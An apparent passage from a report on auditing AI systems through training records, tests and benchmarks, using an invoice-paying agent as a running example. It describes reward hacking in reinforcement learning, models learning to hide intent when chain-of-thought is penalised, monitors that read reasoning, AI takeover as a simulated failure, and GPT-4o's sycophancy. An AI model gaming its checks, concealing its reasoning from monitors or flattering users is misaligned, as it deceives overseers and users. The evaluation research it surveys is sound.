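Much of this disagreement is about what happens after the audit. Requiring a developer to let outsiders verify its claims, and to publish the findings, seems worthwhile on present evidence. The case is much weaker for giving a good score legal force, as SB 813 would have done for certified developers facing a lawsuit, because that treats the score as a prediction of harm. Similarly, an audit report gives the owner of the invoice agent good reason to ask the vendor harder questions, but not to let the agent release payments without a check.

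## How a model was trained as evidence of how it will behave

An auditor can also ask how an AI developer trained its model. Reviewers cannot trace requirements through a learned model as they can through code. The nearest substitute is the record of its training: the data the model learned from, the behaviour that earned it high scores, and the mistakes the developer noticed. As with any surrogate measure, auditors need evidence that this record predicts what the model will do.

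### The stages of training

A language model begins as a very large set of random numerical weights. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used 500 billion tokens for this, followed by 50 billion with a larger share of instructions and specialised material. Most of a model's knowledge of chemistry, accounting or French comes from pretraining.

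In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes scores based on human feedback, feedback from another AI model, and automatic checkers, which developers use for mathematics and programming. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to work through a problem in a long, private chain of thought before they answer.

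Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent buys a pretrained model and trains it further by reinforcement learning on practice invoices, using a program that awards a point for each correct payment. The vendor could give a buyer evidence about both stages of training. The evidence about pretraining would mostly cover what text the model's supplier excluded from the training data, and the evidence about reinforcement learning would cover which behaviour earned points and what information the scoring program had access to.

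### Filtering the pretraining data

Some developers fear that their models could help people make biological weapons. They can train a finished model to refuse such requests, but this protects poorly when the weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing protections. They tested whether a model resists such training better if the dangerous material is left out of its original training data.

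The researchers first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents about the topic. A simple program then flagged any pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of them. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document. A milder version did the same until the last 50 billion tokens, where a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents and the filter kept those the classifier judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

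O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the original text, using the same architecture and number of tokens for each. The experiment directly tests how filtering the training text affects a model, whereas most claims about good training are never tested this way.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about facts that relate to biological weapons but are harmless in themselves. A test-taker who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46% on the standard set, against 25% for blind guessing. The researchers therefore removed every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question, which left 868. They also built a version in which the model never sees the answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed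 no apparent loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with the best existing protections. After harmless training on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the filtered models gained no knowledge of the dangerous topics, whereas the same training quickly made the main rival technique ineffective. That technique, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

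A well-documented filter is therefore good evidence that the model did not absorb a particular body of facts, but it does not stop the model from using those facts when somebody supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, as a search tool would, and the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two techniques complement each other, but no combination of them withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. They also point out that somebody with such a search tool could read the passage directly, which limits how much the model adds.

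The experiment was also limited in scale. The researchers stopped when their unfiltered model answered half of the original questions correctly, so even that model's knowledge was modest. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did read. The questions also test only knowledge, and making a weapon requires much more.

Another of their results shows that a training practice can sound sensible and still have the opposite of its intended effect. They mixed false documents about biological threats into the training text, expecting this to confuse the filtered models further, but it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the text, though wrong, made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions.

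For the owner of the invoice agent, filtering offers little protection against prompt injection, because the filtered models could still use whatever they read.

### Reward hacking in the training record

The vendor's scoring program awards a point when a payment matches the order on file. If the agent can edit the order file during training, it can earn the point by changing the order to match the invoice. Training would then reinforce this behaviour, though nobody intended it, because the program awards the same point either way. Once deployed at the owner's company, the agent would tend to approve forged invoices by altering the orders.

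OpenAI reported in March 2025 that it had given a model partly written programs and rewarded it for making all their tests pass. During training, the model discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every task. A second AI model, which read the first one's reasoning and actions, was very successful at flagging attempts to get round the tests.

Telling a model not to cheat is weak protection. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how reward hacking can spread into wider misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), repeated the work with openly available models. They told the models where the flaws in a programming exercise were and asked them not to exploit those flaws, but the models learned to exploit them anyway during reinforcement learning.

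Researchers disagree on how far the damage from bad training spreads. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two results. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general, for example advising a bored user to try random expired medicines. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst practice tasks they could find, which rewarded cheating. It cheated freely on graded tasks, but on tasks unrelated to grading it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. However, when the researchers said they would grade a harmful request and made the grader visible, the model complied.

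If the later result holds up, rewarded cheating in a training record predicts more cheating when the model believes it is being scored, and is weaker evidence about the rest of its behavior. That would still matter for an invoice agent whose company tells it that it will be rated on the number of invoices cleared each day, because the agent would then be doing a graded task.

A clean record means only that nobody found a rewarded hack, so its value depends on how thoroughly people looked. Suppose the vendor's reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen high-scoring attempts and find no hacks. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 high-scoring attempts were hacks. If the run contained 5 million high-scoring attempts, the record would be consistent with up to 5,000 rewarded hacks. An automatic monitor can read all 5 million, but if the developer penalises whatever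 it flags, training favours hacks that it misses, which is a weakness random sampling doesn't have.

Changes in a model's weights during training may show that it has learned to cheat, without anyone having to read transcripts. Each round of training shifts the weights in some direction. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the few directions that dominated these shifts and found that they changed substantially more in runs where the model learned to cheat than in clean runs. Keeping the updates close to the directions of a clean run delayed the cheating and preserved more of the model's real ability at mathematical reasoning. An auditor with saved copies of a model could look for the same drift. So far the evidence comes from experiments on mathematics, and the method needs a run already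 known to be clean.

Buyers can also compare a developer's account of training with how the finished model behaves. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan's tests of reward hacking cover 25 scenarios and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. A high rate of reward hacking on these tests would cast doubt on any claim that training had not rewarded cheating, but a low rate is less informative because a model may have learned to cheat in ways that none of the scenarios allow.

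### Keeping the reasoning out of the score

OpenAI's monitor worked because the cheating model wrote down what it was doing, which gives developers a reason not to score the reasoning during training. If a grader reads the chain of thought and marks the model down for planning to cheat, the model can improve its score by cheating without mentioning the plan. OpenAI found in the same work that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

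OpenAI now treats this as a rule for training its most capable models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines also tell developers to avoid rewarding hacks, clean the practice tasks using both AI agents and human reviewers, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test. They cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens when people use the model.

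Developers have found this rule hard to keep. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought). Graders had seen the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three Anthropic models. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and discovered that it had made the mistake too, which neither its own staff nor informed outsiders had noticed. Its disclosure, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, names GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models among the affected models.

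OpenAI found no clear sign that accidentally grading models' reasoning during training had done damage, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined the evidence, which had two main parts. Graders gave about the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and a measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake and got the same result, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

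The reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern from the mistake. The rest came from a scenario that the data could not rule out. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down only then. This would affect 15 in a million of all attempts (1.5% × 0.1%), far too few to shift any average. But the training run was so large that this might still be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind at perhaps 3%.

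Nobody outside OpenAI could settle the matter, because it depends on how much reinforcement learning the company does, which is a trade secret. OpenAI ran experiments that, in all but one case, put more samples under this pressure than the released models' training had, and the reasoning did not change in the ways OpenAI measured. Redwood found this evidence convincing for the properties measured but doubted that it extends to rare admissions of bad intent.

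A record that no grader saw a model's reasoning rules out the most direct pressure on the model to disguise its thinking, but other pressures remain. Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on any habit of concealment. Rewards for a polished final answer can also change how the model reasons. Two runs by Golechha and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, may also have an effect. The models trained with and without the penalty both learned to cheat, but only the one trained with it gave reasoning that did not match its output. Two runs are very little evidence, but a log of what graders saw would not show a penalty of this sort.

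OpenAI found that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their chains of thought. The company would usually want to remove such a limitation, but this one is somewhat reassuring, because while it lasts a monitor can catch a good deal of misbehavior, including in models with an imperfect training record.

### Evaluating the training process in many worlds

All this evidence concerns one model that a developer trained once. *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025), a short talk by a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes testing the training process itself. The process is a program written by people that takes in data and produces a trained model. A developer could run the same program many times, each time in a different simulated world, and count how often it produces a model that does serious harm.

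Each world has its own synthetic training data and simulated inhabitants. Its designers also write a small program that checks whether the outcome was a failure, for example because the AI took control, somebody used it to kill everyone, or it treated people unfairly. A computer can then check a principle such as "don't let the AI take over". The simulation can also run for simulated decades, long enough to reach outcomes that would be too dangerous to wait for in reality.

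Kalai left out the mathematics, but the simplest version uses the same calculation as a clean payment record, with worlds in place of payments. If the process failed in 5% or more of all the worlds the designers might generate, the chance of 60 successes in a row in worlds drawn at random would be at most

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

After 60 runs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the process fails in fewer than 5% of worlds. If one run fails, the developer needs 93 runs in total to support the same claim.

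The claim applies to worlds drawn from the simulator. To apply it to the deployed model, the developer has to assume that the real world could plausibly have been drawn from the same collection. Kalai acknowledges this assumption and argues that a broad range of imperfect simulations is more likely to catch a problem than a single attempt to copy reality, because a single inaccurate copy gives no guarantee.

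The assumption probably contributes most of the uncertainty. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that every simulated world lacks something important, such as a real criminal's ingenuity. If the process always fails in that case, the overall chance of failure could be as high as 30% + 70% × 5% = 33.5%. Running another thousand worlds would reduce this only to about 30%. Simulated worlds are also likely to share gaps, since the same people design them and the same AI models may write their text.

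Developers could also tune the process until it passes. A process that fails in 5% of worlds has about a 4.6% chance of passing a test in 60 worlds without a failure. A developer who tries 20 such processes has a 61% chance of seeing at least one pass. Anyone relying on the result would need to know how many processes the developer tried, or have somebody else test the final one in new worlds.

Real training also involves decisions that are not in any program. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes staff who track signs of misbehaviour throughout a training run and decide whether to continue, change or pause it. To test such a process 60 times, the company would have to either write down its rules for intervening, which might be worth doing anyway, or have the staff make those decisions 60 times.

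Kalai calls the proposal expensive. Even the small models in the filtering experiments needed 550 billion tokens each, so 60 worlds would need 33 trillion tokens of invented text, with each world's text consistent with its own invented history. If one run of a leading model took three months and cost $500 million (illustrative figures), 60 runs would cost $30 billion and take 15 years if done one after another. A developer could use much smaller models, but would then have to assume that a process that is safe at a small scale is also safe at a large one. That assumption is especially doubtful for reinforcement learning, since more capable models may find hacks that smaller ones miss.

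The idea is much more practical when a vendor repeats the same training for many customers. Suppose the vendor adapts the invoice agent to each new company by training it further on that company's old invoices, which takes an afternoon. The vendor could invent 60 companies with different suppliers, layouts and fraudsters, adapt the agent to each, and count the companies whose agent breaks the owner's limit. After 60 real customers, the vendor would have a record from real companies, which is better still. A new customer would then only need to judge whether it resembles the earlier ones, which is much easier than judging whether a simulation resembles the world.

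### Who can confirm a training record

Most training records come from the company whose reputation they affect. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering their pretraining data, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it checked the result. Stanford CRFM, a research centre on large general-purpose models, found in a transparency report that OpenAI's description of how it acquired data was unclear. A buyer can therefore verify almost nothing about a developer's claim to have filtered its data.

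OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers keep transcripts of their agents' activity in write-once storage, which nobody can edit. This makes later investigations more reliable and helps protect the transcripts from a model that tries to hide what it did. Write-once storage does not help if the system recorded the wrong thing or if nobody thought to look. The fact that graders could see the reasoning was presumably in OpenAI's own files for several model releases before the scan found it.

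Outsiders can review the developer's account, but in Redwood's review of an OpenAI post, the conclusion depended heavily on how much the reviewer trusted the company. He found the post very reasonable if he assumed that whatever OpenAI left out would support its case, somewhat less reasonable if he relied only on the evidence presented, and not at all convincing if he assumed that OpenAI had chosen what to report in order to persuade. OpenAI answered his most important questions by adding information to the post, which suggests that review before publication is worthwhile even when the reviewer cannot inspect the files.

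Some outsiders now have more access to evidence about how models are trained. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, with access to saved copies of models, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. One claim it will assess is that training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess.

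OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only after OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi thinks the four organisations are good choices but that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Their access still provides much more information than a company's blog post, and an assessor who can see the training data could have checked directly for exposed reasoning.

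Governments have mostly left this to voluntary cooperation so far. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says that risks now emerge during development. The institute wants to help the industry agree on practices that could later inform formal standards, rather than impose requirements. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is sceptical of a stricter scheme in which auditors could halt a company if they found its safety argument unconvincing. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to approve. The same objection applies to training records, because an auditor can confirm that graders never saw the model's reasoning and still not know how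 much safer this makes the model.

Checking the facts about how a model was trained is the easier problem, and standard cryptography could help. Before each segment of training, the developer would give a third party a fingerprint of the data, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data itself. The developer would also save the model's weights between segments. Later, an auditor would pick some segments at random, check their data against the fingerprints, and repeat the training from the weights saved before each segment to see whether it produces the weights saved after it.

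If a developer had falsified 50 of a training run's 1,000 segments, an auditor who repeated 60 at random would have a better than 95% chance of catching at least one, using about 6% of the original computing. If the developer had falsified only one, the chance would be 6%. That one segment could matter, because a few steps of further training can undo a model's protections. Large training runs also rarely repeat exactly, so the auditor would have to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer might hide something within them.

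The vendor of the invoice agent could accept a much stricter check, because the agent's training took an afternoon and an auditor could repeat all of it and compare the results. The check would start from the pretrained model the vendor bought, so the vendor, the auditor and the owner would all have to trust the company that built that model about everything that happened earlier.

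## Tests as stand-ins for behaviour in use

A buyer who cannot confirm how a vendor trained its agent can still test the agent. A random sample of the company's real invoices would measure the failure rate directly, but vendors usually choose invoices that are difficult, easy to obtain or used by competitors, then offer the score as a sign of quality. In the illustrative pilot, the version that scored 92% got 27 payments in 10,000 wrong, not the 800 that an 8% failure rate would produce. To use such a score as a surrogate, buyers need evidence that systems with higher scores fail less often in use.

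Software engineers were looking for such evidence long before language models existed, though they were asking the slightly different question of how to tell whether a set of tests was any good.

### Code coverage and mutation testing

Test adequacy is how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a system, as measured by a stated rule. The most common rule for ordinary software is code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs at least once during the tests. Statement coverage counts the lines that run, and decision coverage counts the branches the program takes. Both are used because a test cannot expose a fault in code it never runs.

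Suppose a program releases the invoice agent's payments only if the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is no larger than the order. A tester checks that it pays an approved supplier who asks for $80 against a $100 order, and that it refuses an unknown supplier who asks for $500 against a $100 order. These two tests run every line and take both branches, so coverage is 100%. Both would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", a mistake that would let an approved supplier collect any amount.

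Mutation testing checks whether the tests would catch such a mistake. A tool makes thousands of copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "or" in place of "and" or a deleted line. If a test fails on a mutant, the tests have killed it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them, and engineers try to leave them out of the count. The two payment tests would not kill the "or" mutant, so the tester would add a third, in which an approved supplier asks for too much.

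Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined whether tests with more coverage kill more mutants. They took five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines, and drew random subsets of the developers' own tests. They drew 1,000 subsets of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on), 31,000 in all, and measured the coverage and mutation score of each.

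Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the correlation between coverage and the share of mutants killed always dropped when they compared only test subsets of equal size. Across subsets of all sizes, the rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95 in every program, where 1 means that both measures put the subsets in the same order. But a bigger subset covers more code and kills more mutants simply because it contains more tests. Among subsets of equal size, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for a library that handles dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size, for a program that reads Microsoft documents. They concluded that low coverage can reveal a neglected part of a program, but that high coverage does not show that the tests are effective.

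Stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative. Aviation guidelines require developers of the most critical software to achieve a strict kind called modified condition/decision coverage, and Inozemtseva and Holmes thought this rule might raise costs without necessarily raising quality. However, their random subsets of tests seldom reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found a benefit only at that level. Aviation developers also write their tests from the requirements and then use coverage to find code the tests missed, which is the use the study supports.

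The study had another gap, since mutants are artificial faults and the share of them killed is itself a surrogate. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 real faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source programs. Developers who fix a fault usually add or strengthen a test that would have caught it, so the researchers could compare the tests from before and after a fix, knowing that the later set detected one more real fault. They had 480 such pairs.

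The improved tests had a higher mutation score in 75% of the pairs but higher statement coverage in only 46%, so coverage alone would have missed more than half of the improvements. The mutation score also rose in 59% of the pairs whose coverage did not change. The researchers also generated 35,141 sets of tests automatically and found that the mutation score tracked the detection of real faults better than coverage did in four of the five programs.

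The mutation score also misses some faults. For 27% of the faults, the test that exposed the fault killed no additional mutants. Better mutation tools could have helped with about a third of these. For the rest, 17% of all faults, the researchers saw no sensible small edit that could imitate the fault, mostly because the programmer had chosen the wrong algorithm or written code that should not have been there. In the payment program, a missing check for duplicate invoices would also be hard to detect, because coverage counts only the lines that exist and mutants alter only those lines.

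### When an AI model writes the tests

Developers now often ask language models to write their tests, and researchers usually judge those tests by coverage. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code that had each once contained a real fault. Some models ran both with and without extended reasoning, giving 13 settings to compare.

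When the models wrote their tests from the corrected code, the settings with higher average branch coverage also caught more real faults, with a correlation of 0.86. The margin of error is wide, roughly 0.59 to 0.96, because there were only thirteen data points, but the result held when the researchers fixed the number of tests. Within any one model the correlation was weak, so coverage helped to identify which model wrote better tests but was a poor guide to which of a given model's test sets were good. As with tumour shrinkage in the cancer trials, a correlation at one level did not guarantee a correlation at another.

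The correlation was weak in every comparison when the models saw the faulty code instead. A model that reads faulty code may mistake the fault for the intended behaviour. One function was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if their contents matched, but the faulty version returned "not equal" when they were stored in different formats. The model wrote a test requiring "not equal". That test runs the faulty line, adds to the coverage, and passes because of the fault.

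A vendor that uses AI to write both its payment program and the tests could report 100% coverage with every test passing, even if the tests treat the program's mistakes as correct. The owner would learn more by working out the correct outcomes of twenty payments without looking at the code, then checking the program's results against them.

### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because every input runs the same code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input gave 100% code coverage for most of the networks they tested. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from earlier units and outputs a number, called its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. The same single inputs gave less than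 10% neuron coverage, so further tests could still raise it.

A made-up network of six neurons that approves or rejects scanned invoices shows how the measure works. The activations below run from 0 to 1.

| Test | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | N5 | N6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary invoice, correctly approved | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B: forged invoice, wrongly approved | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
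| C: a page of random specks, correctly rejected | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, test A activates neurons 1, 3 and 6, so coverage is 3/6, or 50%. Adding test B leaves it at 50%, because the forgery activates the same three neurons. Adding test C instead raises it to 100%. A tester who chose tests to raise coverage would keep test C, a page of specks that no supplier will send, and drop test B, the forgery that exposed a real failure. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0, test B alone covers all six neurons, while at 0.75 the three tests together cover only half.

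Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks and found thousands of errors. Their software altered images and files step by step, both to activate new neurons and to make several similar networks disagree. When the networks disagreed, at least one had to be wrong, so no human had to judge the outputs. One driving network steered correctly on an image of a road but into the guardrail on a slightly darker version. Because the software searched for disagreement directly, its success does not show that activating new neurons helped find the errors.

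Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested neuron coverage separately. They took two standard adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that a network misreads it, and added a term that encouraged the images to activate more neurons. They varied the strength of this term and produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks that read digits, recognise objects or steer cars. They defined a better test set as one with more images that fool the network.

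Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Extra coverage also tended to make the images look less natural (44 of 64 correlations were negative) and sometimes skewed the network's answers towards a few categories. This comes close to what surrogate validation calls a test of response to intervention, and neuron coverage failed it. The result covers only one kind of failure, because fooling a network with a doctored image is different from catching its mistakes on ordinary ones. The researchers warn mainly against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, and do not call it useless.

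*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes research that also found no significant correlation between this kind of coverage and a network's error rate on natural inputs. In some of the work the survey covers, a different measure, surprise coverage, correlated positively with finding errors. It compares the network's internal response to a test with its responses to the training data. One plausible reason for the correlation is that surprise coverage favours inputs unlike those the network learned from, where a learned system is most likely to go wrong.

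A well-regarded measure from 2023 drops the threshold used in earlier ones and measures how widely neurons' activations vary across the tests. In their critique, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out that adding tests can lower the score. Two tests that give a neuron activations of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. If a tester adds two more, at +5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5, even though the larger set tests more of the network's behaviour. The measure's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +5 and −5 gives 25, which rises to 62.5 when the other two are added, whereas starting with +10 and −10 gives 100 and the other two are ignored. In experiments, the order alone changed the score by up to about 10%. The score also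 has no maximum, so testers can't use it to tell when to stop.

Some researchers are now trying these measures on language models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) selected only the measures that were feasible at that scale. It left out an early one whose computation grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons.

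### What a benchmark score measures

Most evidence about language models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that many developers share. A benchmark covers only part of a model's behaviour, but its score is usually taken to reflect a general quality, such as reasoning or safety. The extent to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure is called construct validity, a term from psychology.

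Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were presented as measures of a broad quality that was not clearly defined. About 27% used convenience samples, meaning tasks that were easy to obtain. For example, a benchmark might take its questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Examiners choose easy numbers for such exams, so the score is a poor guide to how well a model calculates with harder ones. The invoice vendor would make the same mistake if it tested on an archive of last year's invoices that kept only the ones that clerks had paid without a query.

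Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models. If one model scores 80% and another 78% on 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about five points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

A single score also doesn't show how an agent fails. Suppose two invoice agents both score 80% on a test. One always succeeds on the same 80% of the invoices and fails on the rest. The other has an 80% chance of success on every invoice. If the owner runs each invoice five times, the first agent gets all five runs right on 80% of the invoices, while the second does so on only about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). Once somebody has identified the invoices the first agent gets wrong, the owner can send them to a clerk, but the second agent could fail on any invoice.

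Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on safety engineering to split reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves consistently from run to run, whether it withstands small changes in its task or surroundings, whether its failures are predictable, and how severe they are. They defined 12 measures across these parts, applied them to 14 models on two benchmarks, and found that gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This evidence suggests that reliability often does not rise in proportion to capability, so buyers, who usually see the capability score, may overestimate how dependable a newer model is.

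Safety benchmarks have a related weakness, because their scores can rise with general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of models' scores on common tests of general ability into one number per model, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that number. Many followed it closely, including a well-known test of truthfulness, so a developer could report better safety scores just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on tests of hazardous knowledge. Some measures, such as certain tests of bias, were largely independent of ability.

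If more capable models make fewer false statements, users are safer whatever the cause, so the score can fairly describe the model. It does not show whether a safety technique worked, because general ability could explain the score. Ren and colleagues want safety research to aim at qualities that researchers can separate from general ability. A buyer can apply the same idea by comparing a model's safety score with those of other models of similar ability, since a score that is typical for the model's ability adds little information.

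### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even a valid test can miss rare behaviour that appears daily once the model is in use, because a developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating the risk of such behaviour before release.

Some researchers estimate the probability that a model will misbehave on each test request, rather than only recording whether it did. They call this the request's elicitation probability. A model picks its words partly at random, so a request that got a harmless answer in a test may still have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. When the dangerous answer is a particular piece of text, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, without sending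 the request 100,000 times.

The forecast comes from the riskiest requests in the test. Each request has a probability *p* of eliciting the behaviour being tested, and *S* is the share of requests at least that risky. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate hundred-year floods from shorter records, suggests that for the riskiest requests, log *S* plotted against −log(−log *p*) forms a straight line. Researchers fit the line to the highest values of *p* they observed and extend it to rarer requests.

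A straight line on this scale means that if *p* is written as 10 to the power −*k*, *k* shrinks by the same factor each time a request becomes ten times rarer. Suppose the vendor tests the invoice agent on 1,000 invoices and estimates the chance that each one leads it to pay the wrong account. If *k* is 5 for the riskiest 1 in 100 and 3 for the riskiest 1 in 1,000, the factor is 0.6.

| Rarity of the invoice | *k* | Chance of a wrong payment | Source |
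|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | about 1 in 63 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.08 | about 1 in 12 | forecast |

The vendor would probably have seen no wrong payments in the test. Yet the forecast chance that at least one of the owner's next 100,000 invoices sends money to the wrong account is about one in twelve.

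Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts against sets of requests up to a thousand times the size of the set used to fit them. The behaviours included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that gain power. Anthropic, where the work took place, reports that 86% of the forecasts of the worst request's risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the invoice agent, a forecast of 1 in 12 could easily correspond to a true risk of 1 in 120. This is too rough to certify a payment system, but it may be enough to stop a release that looked safe after 1,000 tests without a failure.

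The forecast assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. That assumption fails if a fraudster keeps improving an attack. It also fails if a failure needs a trigger that is absent from the test, such as a particular supplier's logo, because none of the tested invoices would show a raised probability to extrapolate from. Somebody also has to name the behaviour before the method can be used.

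### Tests that missed flattery

Tests can miss a behaviour that nobody has named as something to test for, as OpenAI found in 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively, praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and described its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

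The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Its scores on standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests that decided a release measured flattery, so OpenAI had only this vague impression to weigh against several favourable results, and it released the update.

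An A/B test on real users is stronger evidence than most benchmarks, but this one measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and it thinks this weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The ratings probably influenced both the model's training and its approval, as in Goodhart's law.

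Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and block releases over qualitative warnings even when the A/B results were good. The owner of the invoice agent could adopt a similar rule: if two experienced clerks report that the agent seems too willing to accept their corrections, someone writes twenty wrong corrections and counts how many it accepts before the next version goes live.

### Faulty answer keys and counted cheating

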